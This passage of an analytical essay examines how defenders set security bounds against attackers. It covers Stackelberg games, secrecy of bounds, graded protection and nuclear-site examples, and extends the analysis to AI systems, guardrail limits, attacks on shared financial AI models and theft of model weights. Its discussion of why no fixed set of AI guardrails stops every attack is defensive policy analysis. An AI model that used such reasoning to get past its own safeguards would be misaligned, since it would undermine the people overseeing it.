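Critics can also say that future attackers may be more capable. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorists showed little sign of becoming more destructive, and that anyone who expects a sudden change should explain what would cause it. This was a good answer about bombs in 2011, but it is weaker for cyberattacks in 2026 because, within months, AI models went from failing to break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network to succeeding in every completed run.

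The last row of the table is also open to dispute. On Allison's estimate, the extra spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a nuclear attack by 45 percentage points. Mueller and Stewart reply that people who fear such an attack should spend specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. That seems right, because a general increase in security spending is a poor response to one specific danger.

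### An attacker with no limits

Taken literally, the worst possible attacker can get past any defence. The chance of a successful attack is then 100 per cent for all three bounds, and with a loss of 500 the totals are 501, 503 and 510. The lenient bound has the lowest total because money spent on defence achieves nothing, so this seemingly cautious assumption leads analysts to choose the weakest protection.

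Worst-case planners can reply that they don't assume an unlimited attacker. Cryptographers, for instance, limit the attacker's computing power. But some arguments about AI safeguards come close to having no limit. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, discuss a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible attack. They respond by allowing the defender to keep finding and fixing weaknesses. If each of $N$ unresolved attacks has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of discovery in every round of testing, the chance that any remains after $t$ rounds is at most

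$$N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

With a million possible attacks and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one in any given round, the defender would need about 1,830 rounds to be 99 per cent sure of having fixed them all. This assumes that every fix works and lasts through later updates, but further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because models accept longer inputs, the defender may eventually fix each attack but still have some unfixed at any given time.

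### Attackers who react to the bound

An attacker who knows the bound can bring enough people or equipment to exceed it, or choose another target, so $p(c)$ can depend on the bound. The formula assumes that it doesn't, as if $p(c)$ were the chance of a flood.

Economists study this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Suppose the defender chooses one of the three bounds, and an attacker must spend 2 to beat the lenient one, 6 to beat the middle one or 15 to beat the strict one. An attacker who spends enough always succeeds and causes a loss of 500. An attacker stays away if the required spending is more than success is worth to them. The table shows the defender's total cost.

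| Value of success to the attacker | Lenient | Middle | Strict | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 501 | 3 | 10 | Middle |
| 10 | 501 | 503 | 10 | Strict |
| 20 | 501 | 503 | 510 | Lenient |

Making the bound slightly stricter may now have no benefit, while making it stricter still may stop the attack. For an attacker who values success at 10, the middle bound is the worst choice, although it was the best in the first table for the same loss. If the attacker values success at 20, none of the three bounds works and the defender needs a different kind of protection.

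AI can change the result without changing anyone's motives. If it halves the cost of every attack, an attacker who values success at 10 can beat the strict bound at a cost of 7.5 and will now attack. The defender's total rises from 10 to 510. A bound that only just deters attackers therefore needs a margin for falling attack costs, but nobody knows how large it should be. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, call the attacker "the new uncalibrated object" in their models and think the most important unknown is how much ability AI gives attackers. They suggest estimating this from tests of leading models' hacking skills, but warn that the tests are new and the ability keeps changing.

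Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, also analyze a hypothetical attacker who can strike either one financial firm or the AI model that many firms share. The shared model is better defended, but the harm from breaking it grows with the number of firms that use it. With their illustrative numbers, a profit-seeking criminal switches to the shared model once 36 firms depend on it, and a saboteur who cares little about cost switches at five. Records of past attacks can therefore mislead, because they come mostly from criminals who prefer easy targets, and the saboteur may not appear in them until the first disaster.

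Better detection can also push attackers towards undetectable methods. In another example, more spending on detection raises those methods' share of attackers' effort from 14 per cent to over 99 per cent. But the model holds attackers' total effort fixed, so they can't give up. This assumption probably makes detection look less effective than it is against criminals who would find another way to make money.

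Nagaraj and Lee prefer to remove the dangerous ability. If a bank's AI agent has no authority to make irrevocable payments, an attacker who takes control of it can't use it to make them, however skilled the attacker. Monitoring, by contrast, has to improve as attackers do. In their model, though, removal is a one-time expense, while a bank that gives up a useful function may lose money every year.

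Real attackers also make mistakes, as the al Qaeda operatives did when they wrongly thought the airspace around a nuclear plant was protected. *Beyond Best Response* (2026), a study of deception as a network defence, uses a number $\lambda$ for how reliably an attacker picks the most rewarding option. In the usual form of such models, an attacker choosing between two targets whose rewards differ by one unit picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if $\lambda$ is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is 5. Experiments with people typically give values between 0.5 and 2. For a defender with no data, the paper suggests either using 5 as a single value or planning against the whole range. Every value tested gave the defender a better result than assuming a perfectly rational attacker. The five most important parts of the network to protect were the same under either assumption,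 so a defender can often decide what to protect first without deciding how rational the attacker is.

### Keeping the bound secret

Suppose an attacker who values success at 10 knows the three possible bounds but not which one a site uses, and thinks each equally likely. Spending 2 gives a one-in-three chance of success and an expected profit of about 1.3. Spending 6 raises the chance to two in three but lowers the expected profit to about 0.7, and spending 15 guarantees a loss. The attacker therefore spends 2, which fails against a site with the middle bound. If that site's bound had been public, the attacker would have spent 6 and succeeded.

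But secrecy hurts a site with the strict bound, which now has to fight off an attacker that publishing the bound would have kept away. The middle site also loses its advantage if the bound leaks, which is why Kerckhoffs' principle is to avoid relying on a secret that is slow to replace. And secrecy prevents outsiders from challenging the bound. A reasonable compromise is to publish how the regulator chooses the bound and who is responsible for threats beyond it, keep the exact numbers secret, and let independent auditors check them.

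### Matching protection to the possible loss

In the first table, a larger loss justified a stricter bound even though the attackers were the same. This is why analysts use graded protection, defending more strongly where a successful attack would do more harm. Google DeepMind, for example, sets higher security levels for models that could automate AI research than for models that help with cyberattacks.

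Graded protection works badly when the grades don't match the harm an attack could cause. Kirkham and Kuperman point out that US research reactors licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission don't have to defend against the attackers that power plants plan for. The lower standard makes some sense for sabotage, since a small reactor would release much less radiation, but it makes no sense for theft, because stolen bomb material is equally dangerous wherever it comes from. An attacker who wants the material will choose the less protected site, so extra guards at the other one won't prevent the theft.

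Kirkham and Kuperman want one bound for every nuclear site where an attack could be catastrophic, including power reactors and weapons stores, because they argue that the government lacks reliable information about which of these attacks would be worse or which targets terrorists prefer. If a private owner can't afford the necessary protection, they want the government to supply the rest instead of lowering the assumed threat. Their argument is strongest for sites that hold the same material. For other sites, even a rough ranking of consequences seems better than none when money is limited.

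The right grade can also change even if the protected system does not. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an AI model becomes a more attractive target as more firms adopt it, so its security requirements should rise with both its adoption and its capabilities.

### Planning for attacks beyond the bound

A bound limits which attackers a defence must stop, but a defender can also reduce the harm done by attackers who exceed it. Suppose an emergency plan costs 0.5 a year and cuts a loss of 10,000 by 70 per cent. The strict bound alone has a total of 40. Adding the plan lowers that to 19.5, but the middle bound with the plan has a total of 18.5, so the stricter bound is unnecessary in this example.

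Majumdar and Chavan treat spending on finding weaknesses and spending on repair after a break-in as separate choices. In their simulations, faster repair shortens the time an attacker has inside a system but doesn't make a break-in less likely. Faster repair helps when harm builds up over time, as when a criminal is misusing a hosted AI model and the developer can suspend the account. It does little against the theft of model weights, because the harm is permanent once the thief has a copy. Defenders should therefore spend more on prevention where they have no way to recover.

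Someone also has to be responsible for the remaining risk, such as attacks with the weapons that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed from its assumed threat in 2003. Kirkham and Kuperman say that the government often doesn't supply the protection that nuclear operators are excused from providing. A useful record would list each excluded ability, the organisation that has agreed to deal with it, and the date of the last joint exercise.

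Clarke warns against relying on such promises, because organisations fail in disasters. The people nearby are the real first responders, so Clarke wants resources to go to workplaces, neighbourhoods and other local groups. By Clarke's account, before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, engineers had a way to keep the water out of New Orleans and researchers could say how many residents wouldn't leave, but officials had not prepared. Experts had predicted the disaster, so ordinary planning based on likelihood should have been enough to justify preparing.

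Mueller and Stewart would also plan the response to an attack. They think avoiding overreaction is by far the most cost-effective measure against terrorism. They note that after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, voters accepted a response made up mostly of careful police work and seeking compensation for victims' families. Officials can decide before an attack which emergency measures they would introduce, and give each one an expiry date.
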